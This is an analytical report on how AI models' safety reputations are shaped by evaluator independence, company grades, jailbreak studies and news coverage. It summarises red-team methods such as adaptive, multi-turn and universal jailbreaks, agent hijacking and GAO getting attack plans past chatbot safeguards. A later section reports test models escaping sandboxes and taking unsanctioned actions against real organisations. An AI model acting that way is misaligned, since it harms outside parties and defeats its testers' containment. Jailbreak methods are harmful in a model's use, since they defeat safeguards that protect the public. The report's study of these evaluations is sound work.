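Transluce follows a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the members are closely tied to the AI industry through wealthy donors, their foundations and staff who move between the two. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard requires testers to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly bar a competitor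 from controlling them. Bak-Coleman adds that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

The Forum could close those gaps. Bak-Coleman also raises the problem that an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the company, and no disclosure rule can fix that. Such ties create a motive for bias, but showing actual bias would require comparing these evaluators' results with those of testers who lack the ties.

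### The terms of access

Invitations became much more important in September 2026, when leaders of frontier companies called for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders with almost as much access as an employee. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the idea and proposed that these evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and also markets a monitoring product.

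The first dispute was about payment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would pay the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. The day before, the AI Evaluator Forum had published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), demanding that evaluators keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings and have no other significant business with the company. An ordinary fee meets the payment condition, but the condition on other business is harder for a large consultancy to meet, since such firms often help clients adopt the same models.

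Government funding also creates pressures. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had recently asked officials at the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report informally to a White House office.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relayed a Reuters investigation based on two people who knew about the talks. It reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to let evaluators work freely, but until at least 5 October both wanted strict control over what evaluators published, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and what to publish. New evaluators need Anthropic's approval for their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said that it normally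 removes only confidential details, and that evaluators may disclose when the cuts are large.

OpenAI's arrangement is easier for outsiders to judge, because they can at least learn that something is missing. A sign-off right is more worrying, because the evaluator knows about it even if the company never uses it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles also include time to fix findings before publication. This delay is sensible when a report describes a working attack, but it also lets the company release its fix at the same time as the bad news.

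On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and said METR would publish its results. One of Anthropic's criteria is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. A week later, in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) still asked whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

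METR's earlier work gives some idea of what reviewers can do with access. METR (2026) used non-public material to review Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. An outsider with only the public model could not have done this. METR published both its original review and an updated one, and described how they differed. But the review concerns one company's claim about its own models, so a buyer can't use it to judge whether Claude is safer than Gemini.

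Embedded evaluators may never answer that question unless the same people can use the same methods at several companies. According to Stan, one idea under discussion is to ban reviewers from working at two labs at once. The ban would protect trade secrets but exclude the people best placed to compare the labs.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, arguing that safety claims rest "entirely" on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies choose. That is too strong for jailbreaks, since testers can attack a public model without an invitation, but it is closer to the truth for claims that depend on training records or internal incidents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to withstand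 deception. Labeling every published claim with its level would give readers some idea of how thoroughly it had been checked.

### From a company's grade to its models

Many people judge a model by its maker without looking at test results. The best-known company grades are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer edition, seven experts read evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Each expert chose their own weights and graded the companies, and the institute averaged the grades.

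eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic's score as 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, ahead of OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the experts disagreed. If all seven counted equally, one expert marking a company a full letter lower throughout would cut its average by 0.14. About three would have to do so to erase Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. The lead is therefore unlikely to be one person's doing, but it is a lead between a C+ and a C.

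eWeek warns that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. Others blur the distinction. The Independent ran a caption with its story on the December 2025 edition in which researchers had rated the likes of ChatGPT and Gemini, although the grades in the story belong to companies. The summer edition is also already old by the standards of the industry. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, five months before GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 came out.

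The index also partly overlaps with other evidence about models, because the experts' material includes model cards and benchmark results. The institute credited Alibaba with "stronger-than-expected benchmark performance" and told the French company Mistral to improve its weak results. A buyer who sees a high benchmark score and a high company grade may be counting some of the same evidence twice.

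Governments judge companies too. Fortune reported that the US Department of War had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over language that would have let the Pentagon use the company's models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The label limited military agencies' and defence contractors' use of Claude, regardless of how well the model resisted jailbreaks.

### "Not a safe AI company"

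On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and people from across the AI industry. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organised the statement, contrasted this criticism with Anthropic's public safety branding in its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

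*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' main charges against Anthropic. The organisers say the company warns about AI that improves itself while presenting that same work to investors as a core advantage. They also say it dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. These charges concern the company's conduct, not how Claude responds to harmful requests, so they could all be true even if its models resisted every known jailbreak.

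Some of them also apply to Anthropic's competitors. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. It also criticised the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI for reassuring public messages that did not match their companies' conduct. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, signed the November statement months after the institute had ranked Anthropic first with a C+. His signature is consistent with that ranking because the highest grade can still be a poor one. But someone who sees only the statement may conclude that Claude is less safe than GPT or Gemini, which the statement does not claim.

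The signatories also have interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which a month earlier had been in early talks with Anthropic about becoming one of its evaluators. The same standard should apply to critics as to testers, though these interests don't make the criticism wrong.

Before the statement appeared, Anthropic told the departing researcher that it had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks". That answers a charge of concealment better than the charge of racing ahead. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute complains instead that Anthropic has focused on possible future catastrophes at the expense of harm from current systems. A company can earn a reputation for safety by working on the risks of future systems and still leave its customers exposed to harm from current ones.

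A reputation for safety is worth money, but it also carries risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reported that Anthropic warned investors its views on safety could bring political backlash and disproportionate regulation. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible violations. The agency reportedly demanded documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. These documents could reveal test results that the companies left out of their launch posts, though a subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing.

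## How red-team reports and news stories affect a model's reputation

Outsiders usually challenge a company's account of its own model by publishing an attack that worked. One successful attack is enough to refute a developer's claim that its model will never help with a certain kind of request, no matter who found the attack or how long they searched.

A single successful attack gives very little information about how often the model fails. One attacker may succeed on the first attempt and another on the ten-thousandth, and both can publish the same screenshot. The attack also can't show that a rival model is any better unless the attacker tried the same thing on the rival. Attackers and journalists have little reason to report failed attempts, so readers mostly hear about models that somebody chose to attack and managed to break.

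### DeepSeek R1 and the 50 prompts

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek was in the news for R1, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American models and reportedly cost a fraction as much to train. At the end of that month, Cisco and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania published a test of R1's safeguards that cost less than $50 to run. They drew 50 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench, a public benchmark from 2024, and ran an automated jailbreaking program on each. Software checked for refusals, and people verified the jailbreaks.

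The program succeeded on all 50 requests. That is much more informative than a single success, because Cisco fixed the number of requests in advance and reported every result. The usual way to put a margin of error on a rate p from n trials is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), but at p = 1 the margin shrinks to zero, as if 50 trials had settled the matter for good. The Wilson interval avoids this. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

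(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

When every trial succeeds, the upper limit is 100% and the lower limit simplifies to n ÷ (n + z²). For Cisco's test, the lower limit is 50 ÷ 53.84, or about 93%.

So the true rate was probably between 93% and 100% for HarmBench requests with this attack program and Cisco's settings. That range doesn't apply to other attacks, other kinds of request, or the same requests made without an attack.

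Cisco ran the same test on several other models. SecurityWeek reported a 26% success rate for OpenAI's o1 and a range of 36% to 96% for the rest. The 36% belonged to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. Converted back into counts out of 50, the results look like this:

| Model | Successful attacks out of 50 | 95% Wilson interval |
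|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 93% to 100% |
| Weakest of the other models | 48 | 87% to 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 24% to 50% |
| OpenAI o1 | 13 | 16% to 40% |

The test clearly separates R1 from o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not from the next-weakest model, which differs from R1 on only two requests. If the two models were equally weak, both differences would favour the same model half the time by chance. Readers noticed this at the time, and one commented under Cisco's post that Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-4o "don't fare much better".

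The press coverage focused on R1. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an 'F' in Safety From Researchers* called it the least secure mainstream model to undergo this type of testing. The F grade doesn't appear in Cisco's post. Gizmodo also described 50 separate attacks, and Fortune (2025) described 50 common "jailbreak" prompts, but the 50 items were harmful requests, and Cisco used one attack method on all of them. Fifty different methods that all worked would have been evidence of a much broader weakness.

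Cisco also went further than its data when it suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including the techniques that teach a model to reason at length, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Testing that idea would require comparing models that differ in little besides their training. OpenAI's o1 is also a reasoning model, and it resisted the attacks best. DeepSeek may simply have put little effort into safety training, as another commenter proposed. Cisco also used the result to stress the need for third-party guardrails, which it sells, and said its testing method was similar to the one in its AI Defense product.

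### The standards agency's comparison

A government test eight months later supported the main finding. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing centre within the US standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4). NIST published the results in September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. R1-0528 was the most secure of the DeepSeek models, but under a common jailbreaking technique it complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

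CAISI's result is stronger evidence than Cisco's because CAISI had no guardrails to sell and used a different set of comparison models. The finding that DeepSeek was easy to jailbreak therefore no longer depended on one company's test. Cisco's lowest American rate was 26% and CAISI's combined American rate was 8%, but this doesn't show that American models improved between January and September, because both the models and the test had changed.

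CAISI also tested agents for hijacking, its term for prompt injection. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow the injected instructions. The release doesn't give the underlying rates, which could be 12% for R1-0528 and 1% for the American models, or 96% and 8%. A buyer deciding whether to let an agent read email would want to know which is closer.

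CAISI also may not have tested all the models under the same conditions. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that CAISI ran the models on its own computers, not through their makers' services. It could do this with DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, whose trained parameters, or weights, are public. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4, so CAISI presumably used those through the companies' services, where filters could have lowered the American rate. Comparing DeepSeek with gpt-oss alone would be fairest, but the release gives only the combined 8%. Even so, chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 86 percentage points, and a company choosing between DeepSeek's open weights and GPT-5 as OpenAI sells it would face that same difference in protection.

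Officials drew broader conclusions than the test covered. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in the release that the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, and none from Europe or other Chinese developers.

CAISI's later work gives a reason not to generalize from DeepSeek and say that Chinese models are easy to jailbreak. In 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released in June. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American reference models and would help develop cyber exploits. But it appeared "potentially more robust" against jailbreaks and agent hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. The assessment was not a retest of R1, and it can't show whether DeepSeek's newer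 models have improved.

### The four anonymous chatbots

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Many people could easily mistake its November report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026, GAO-27-108814), for a ranking. GAO found that all four models produced feasible information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. The requests triggered safeguards in every case, such as refusals, removed answers or suspended accounts, but GAO got around them with common techniques.

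GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned two chatbots to each. It also randomly assigned each chatbot a letter from A to D and published the results under those letters. The published results contain no clue to which chatbot each letter stands for.

Knowing the four chatbots' names wouldn't help much. Platforms A and B had a different task from C and D, so a difference between the pairs could come from the scenario. All four also had the same result on the most important question, since GAO obtained a plan from each and judged each one viable. The time limit isn't a good basis for comparing them either, because GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. GAO tested each chatbot only once, and the Wilson interval for one success in one trial runs from 21% to 100%, so the test established that a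 determined user could succeed but little about how often.

The result is strong evidence that chatbots can be made to plan terrorist attacks. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Most jailbreak tests do less, and many judge a response only by reading it. Mascaro (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, that the checks also found mistakes in some of the plans. GAO acknowledges on its summary page that the information "wasn't new" and says the danger is the speed, because the chatbots assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months.

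GAO's findings don't conflict with FAR.AI's good results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because FAR.AI was looking for universal jailbreaks, while GAO tested other subjects and needed only one successful conversation. GAO also finished testing before Fable 5 came out in June. By the time the report was public, Google could reply that GAO had tested earlier models.

Much of the coverage differed in emphasis from GAO's written account. The failure is in the headline of Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) and in the summary introducing *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026). GAO wrote that the safeguards triggered and investigators then circumvented them, which is more informative because a refusal or a suspended account slows an attacker and may alert the company, even if the attacker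 eventually succeeds. But GAO's Kevin Walsh also said that the safeguards "failed" in "our single test of each of these companies", according to The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), an automated comparison of 11 outlets' stories.

News coverage also blurred some details. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) opened with bomb plots from the world's leading AI platforms, although only two of the four had that scenario. It clearly explained further down that GAO had tested each chatbot once and hadn't disclosed which produced which result, but readers who stopped after the first paragraph would have missed both points. The Stochastic Parrot found that outlets varied in how many of GAO's caveats they reported, including the caveat that the sample was not statistically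 significant.

In short, the safeguards of all four chatbots failed once. This should lower a buyer's confidence in any claim that one of them can't be misused, but it shouldn't change how the buyer ranks the four.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, developers began to report that models had got into real organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI's disclosure came first and prompted Anthropic to search its own records, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) then reported an incident from its own test of a Claude model.

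| Disclosed in 2026 | Models | How they reached outside systems | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Several OpenAI models | Exploited an unknown flaw to leave an isolated test environment, then accessed the AI platform Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 30 July | Claude models, in three incidents | A misconfigured test was connected to the internet | Anthropic |
| 4 August | Claude Mythos 5 | Testers had deliberately allowed internet access | AISI |
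| 9 September | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A misconfigured test was connected to the internet | Anthropic |

Meta and Google also confirmed cases. CNN covered Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express covered Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

These incidents show that a model being tested can affect people outside the test, which is more worrying than a bad answer. They are hard to compare because the test conditions differed. The OpenAI models had to break out of their environment, while the Claude models in Anthropic's four incidents didn't have to because a mistake had left theirs open. The Claude models' instructions also described a simulation with no internet access. So the incidents can't show whether Claude would have broken out of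 a sealed environment, or whether OpenAI's models would have attacked real targets in Anthropic's misconfigured one.

The Claude incidents are also weak evidence about the products that customers use, because Anthropic and AISI ran the models without the cyber safeguards that come with general releases, as is standard when measuring hacking ability. They are better evidence about how the trained models behave as agents and how carefully the testers contained them. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

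The available rates differ widely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs of AISI's test, or 21% (Wilson interval about 11% to 35%). Anthropic's July review found three incidents spanning six of 141,006 runs, or about one run in 23,500, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026).

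Both figures can be right. AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, while Anthropic searched runs in which it thought Claude could have obtained access, and in many of those Claude may never have had the chance. They also counted different things. AISI counted any harmful step beyond the scope of the test, while Anthropic counted unauthorised access to real systems. A journalist could cite AISI's figure to make Claude look reckless or Anthropic's to make it look almost harmless, but neither is the rate for a customer's coding agent.

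### Why searching harder can make a company look worse

Anthropic's own count of these incidents rose from none to four between 29 July and 9 September. All four had already happened, and the count rose only because the search changed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the July review used an AI agent to find relevant transcripts and missed a set in which the models also had internet access. Staff found the missing set in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator, and it contained the fourth incident, from January. If Anthropic had not agreed to share its records with a reviewer, it might still count only three incidents.

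Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, gave the impression that the wider search had uncovered the incidents, when Anthropic already knew about all four. The headline also refers to four models instead of four incidents.

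The number of incidents the public hears about depends on several things besides the models:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share of records searched × share of those caught × share published

Suppose company X has 5 serious incidents in a year of testing and company Y has 20. X searches all its records, catches 80% of the incidents and publishes all 4 that it finds. Y searches a tenth of its records, catches half of the incidents in that tenth and publishes the 1 that it finds. X appears four times as dangerous as Y, although it had a quarter as many incidents. A company that searches nothing reports zero incidents, which the public can't distinguish from a perfect record.

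The first term in the formula also depends on more than the model. The same outside partner built all four tests in which Anthropic found incidents. A developer that used a different partner would have avoided that particular mistake, regardless of how its models behave on the open internet.

An incident still isn't a point in a company's favour. Real organisations suffered the intrusions, and Anthropic only began its review after OpenAI had disclosed its own case. Anthropic also learned of the Mythos 5 incident from a government tester's work, and it relied on Claude to review the flagged transcripts. It is fair to question whether a company's own model is best suited to review that company's mistakes, although METR's planned review and the independent report published alongside Anthropic's October assessment partly address this objection. Readers can reasonably hold the conduct against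 the company, and they can reasonably ignore the comparison of totals unless the companies also publish how many records they searched and how.

Red teaming also subjects some models to more scrutiny than others. Attackers can work on an open-weight model such as R1 for as long as they like, because they don't need an account that its maker could suspend. The White House's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, so official findings about Chinese models will keep appearing whether or not those models are getting worse. AISI's finding about Mythos 5 depended on testing it with its safeguards switched off. Outsiders can't do this with a proprietary model unless the company cooperates, so a developer could avoid a result like 9 in 43 by refusing such tests.

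### From coverage to opinion

The claim that the DeepSeek, GAO and test-escape stories changed which models people consider safe is an inference from headlines and from how particular people reacted. Testing it would take a survey that asks buyers or the public to compare the safety of several named models, and repeats the question after a major story. Researchers could test it better by showing the story to a random half of the participants and comparing their answers with everyone else's. A general poll about worry over AI wouldn't be enough, because someone can become more afraid of AI without changing their mind about whether Claude is safer than Grok.

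Officials' reactions are the easiest to trace. Mascaro reported that Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the GAO report, responded by promising hearings on AI risks once she becomes chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January. Her response was about AI companies in general, which fits a test that found the same weakness in all four chatbots. Lutnick's response to the CAISI evaluation, by contrast, was about which country's models to trust.

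Readers of Cisco's post disagreed about what the 100% result meant. One hoped that developers and organisations would stop using R1 until further notice. Others saw its lack of refusals as an advantage, and one called it "more secure than o1 if anything" because people can run it on their own hardware. They were using "secure" to mean different things. Commenters on a security company's blog are not a representative sample, but their disagreement shows how a red-team result can damage a model's reputation with one group and improve it with another.

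NIST reported in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models on model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, the month of Cisco's test. They might have risen faster without the bad publicity. Some of the people downloading may have known about the jailbreaks and planned to add their own filters, or wanted a model for work in which jailbreaks hardly matter. Download counts don't distinguish those people from the ones who had never heard of the test.

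## How the choice of attack changes the ranking

Anyone who tests models for jailbreaks has to decide how many attempts the attacker gets and whether the attacker can change approach after a refusal. Two testers who decide differently can rank the same models in opposite orders, even if they use the same harmful requests.

### More tries can reverse the order

Suppose an attack on a particular request succeeds with probability p on each try. It fails with probability 1 − p, so if the tries are independent, k tries in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is

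1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

In a hypothetical comparison, Model A always complies on 5% of harmful goals and never on the other 95%, while Model B complies 2% of the time on each goal.

| Tries per goal | Attack success rate, A | Attack success rate, B | Safer model |
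|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% | B |
| 2 | 5% | 4% | B |
| 3 | 5% | 6% | A |
| 10 | 5% | 18% | A |
| 100 | 5% | 87% | A |

A's rate stays at 5% because the attacker achieves that share of the goals on the first try and can't achieve the rest with more tries. B looks less than half as vulnerable as A after one try but about 17 times as vulnerable after a hundred.

With one attempt, the success rate is the average of p over all the goals. With more attempts, it also depends on how p varies from goal to goal, and real models probably fall between A and B. In Anthropic's coding results for Claude Opus 4.5, the attack success rate rose from 4.7% for one attempt to 63.0% for a hundred. If every goal had been equally easy and the attempts independent, the formula would give 99% for a hundred. The actual rate is much lower, so many of the goals must be far harder than the average suggests.

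The formula is only a guide, because attackers learn from their failures, which makes later tries better than earlier ones, and a company can suspend an account before the hundredth try. The right number of tries also depends on whom the buyer is worried about. One try reasonably represents an employee who asks something on impulse, while a criminal with a script can make thousands.

### One try against the best of 392

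Published research has mixed up these budgets. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that compared its own new attack with an established one on Llama 2 13B Chat, an old open-weight model from Meta. The new attack had a success rate of 0.89 and the established one 0.31. But the new attack drew 392 responses to each request, and a program picked the most promising one for judging, while the established attack got one response per request. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

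The new attack may still be better, but we can't tell from those two numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the older attack 392 tries too, which would have been possible because it generated 500 versions of each prompt along the way. The same mismatch in tries between two companies' system cards could make one model look three times as vulnerable as an identical one.

They also tested repetition alone by sending Llama 2 7B Chat 160 unaltered requests from a large study of 17 jailbreak methods, 50 times each. The model complied at least once with 83% of them. In the original study, a single try had worked on 31%. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% with about 50 tries, and most of the others had stayed below 60% on Llama 2. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, and some of the requests were barely harmful (one asked for tips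 on using adult dating apps). Still, a jailbreak that works on 60% of requests in 50 tries may owe most of its success to repetition.

In another of their experiments, a single model showed something close to the contrast between models A and B. When they changed Llama 2's text generation settings, the success rate for one try mostly stayed near 20%, but the rate over 49 tries rose. The new settings gave more of the requests a small chance of working without making the average request more likely to work.

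Repeating a request gets an attacker much less from current models, at least on the most dangerous subjects. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, describes sending 360 plain requests about weapons and hacking to four models, ten times each. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of the requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol tie on this test, but their results differ widely once the attacker uses jailbreaks.

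### Fixed and adaptive attacks

In a fixed attack, the tester prepares the prompts in advance and doesn't revise them. In an adaptive attack, the tester uses the model's replies to revise the next attempt. Fixed attacks are cheaper and easier to repeat, and every model gets the same prompts. But developers can study and block them, and a real attacker who gets a refusal will usually try something else.

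Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, tested the same models with two sets of fixed attacks and one adaptive attack, in which a second AI model keeps rewriting the request. They ran the tests on their platform, built at the Qatar Computing Research Institute. The scores below show the percentage of attacks each model resisted.

| Model | Fixed attacks, first set | Fixed attacks, second set | Adaptive attack |
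|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96 |
| GPT-5 mini | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.1 | 97.1 | 38 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 96.8 | 99.7 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.9 | 96.2 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 64.9 | 5 |

Grok 4.1 Fast did very slightly better than GPT-5 mini on both sets of fixed attacks, but 37 points worse on the adaptive attack. A tester who ran only the fixed attacks would have called the two models equally secure or put Grok slightly ahead.

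Nearly all the adaptive scores are whole numbers, which suggests that each model was tested on 100 goals. If so, a gap of 37 points is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the gap between 96 and 99 at the top could easily be. Each prompt ran only once, so these results are weak evidence of what a more persistent attacker would achieve.

In the main results, Deniz and colleagues call the two models "GPT-5" and "Grok 4.1". They disclose only in an appendix that they tested GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, and that "Claude-4.5" is Haiku, the smallest model in its family. None of the three is its company's flagship, so it would be a mistake to quote the table as a comparison of flagships.

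The platform averages the three columns into one jailbreak score, which gives GPT-5 mini 90 and Grok 4.1 Fast 78. Two of the three columns are fixed attacks that most recent models resist, so this 12-point gap is only a third of the gap on the adaptive attack. The average also hides how much each model's results vary by category. A model's best and worst category scores within each jailbreak test differed by 47 points on average, and Deniz and colleagues conclude that resisting one style of jailbreak is almost no guarantee of resisting another.

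Even when the attacks are fixed, the scoring method can change the ranking. MLCommons' *Jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* describes a benchmark that applies publicly known attacks and reports a "Resilience Gap", the drop in a model's rate of acceptable responses under attack. Suppose one model falls from 99% to 80% and another from 75% to 65%. The second has the smaller gap, 10 points against 19, but gives more unsafe responses both with and without the attack. A buyer would need to see both rates for each model as well as the gap.

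### Single prompts and conversations

Some models that hold up well against one hostile message give way over a longer exchange. At Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 proprietary models with 2,006 single prompts each, and with a total of 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt from turn to turn. These are the attack success rates for six of the models, so lower is better:

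| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally vulnerable to single-prompt attacks, but GPT-5.4 is more than twice as vulnerable as Claude Opus 4.5 in conversations. Nova 2 Lite has the fourth-worst result of the 15 models on single prompts and the best in conversations, so it ranks below GPT-5.4 in one part of the report and above it in the other.

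All three Amazon models resisted attacks better in conversation than in single prompts, by 26 to 35 points. An attacker in a conversation can open with the single prompt and carry on if it fails, so no model should have done noticeably better in conversation if both tests had used the same requests and counted success per request. But the requests seem to cover different subjects in the two tests, and Cisco counted individual attacks rather than whole conversations, with an average of nearly five attacks per conversation. Some of the reordering may therefore come from these differences rather than from the switch to conversation.

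The ranking within the conversation test doesn't have that problem, because every model in it faced the same kind of attack. Cisco sorted the attacks into five families by strategy. Averaged over all the models, the families' success rates ranged only from 20% to 30%, but within each family the rates for the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart. Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off did badly against all five, so its place near the bottom doesn't depend on which family a tester uses.

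The rankings in the middle of the table are less certain. Seven of the models, including all five from Anthropic, fall between 11% and 17%, too close to rank with much confidence. Each model faced about 466 attacks, but these came from only about 97 conversations, and attacks in the same conversation are likely to succeed or fail together. The true margins of error are therefore probably wider than those calculated for 466 separate attacks. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the content filters and standing instructions that a finished product might add.

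### FAR.AI's price for breaking a model

An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak doesn't need many tries at each request, so FAR.AI measured how hard it is to find one. Timm and colleagues applied FAR.AI's 75% threshold separately in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They counted an attack as universal if it met the threshold in any one domain.

The researchers collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random and had one experienced red-teamer assemble another 500. Running every attack on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so they screened the attacks in stages. An attack first had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least 12 of 24 new ones. They ran the attacks that passed both stages on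 all 72 of the domain's requests. The screen would rarely reject a good attack. For example, one that works on 75% of requests has less than a 3% chance of failing the first stage.

The final round of testing took place in July 2026:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
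| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

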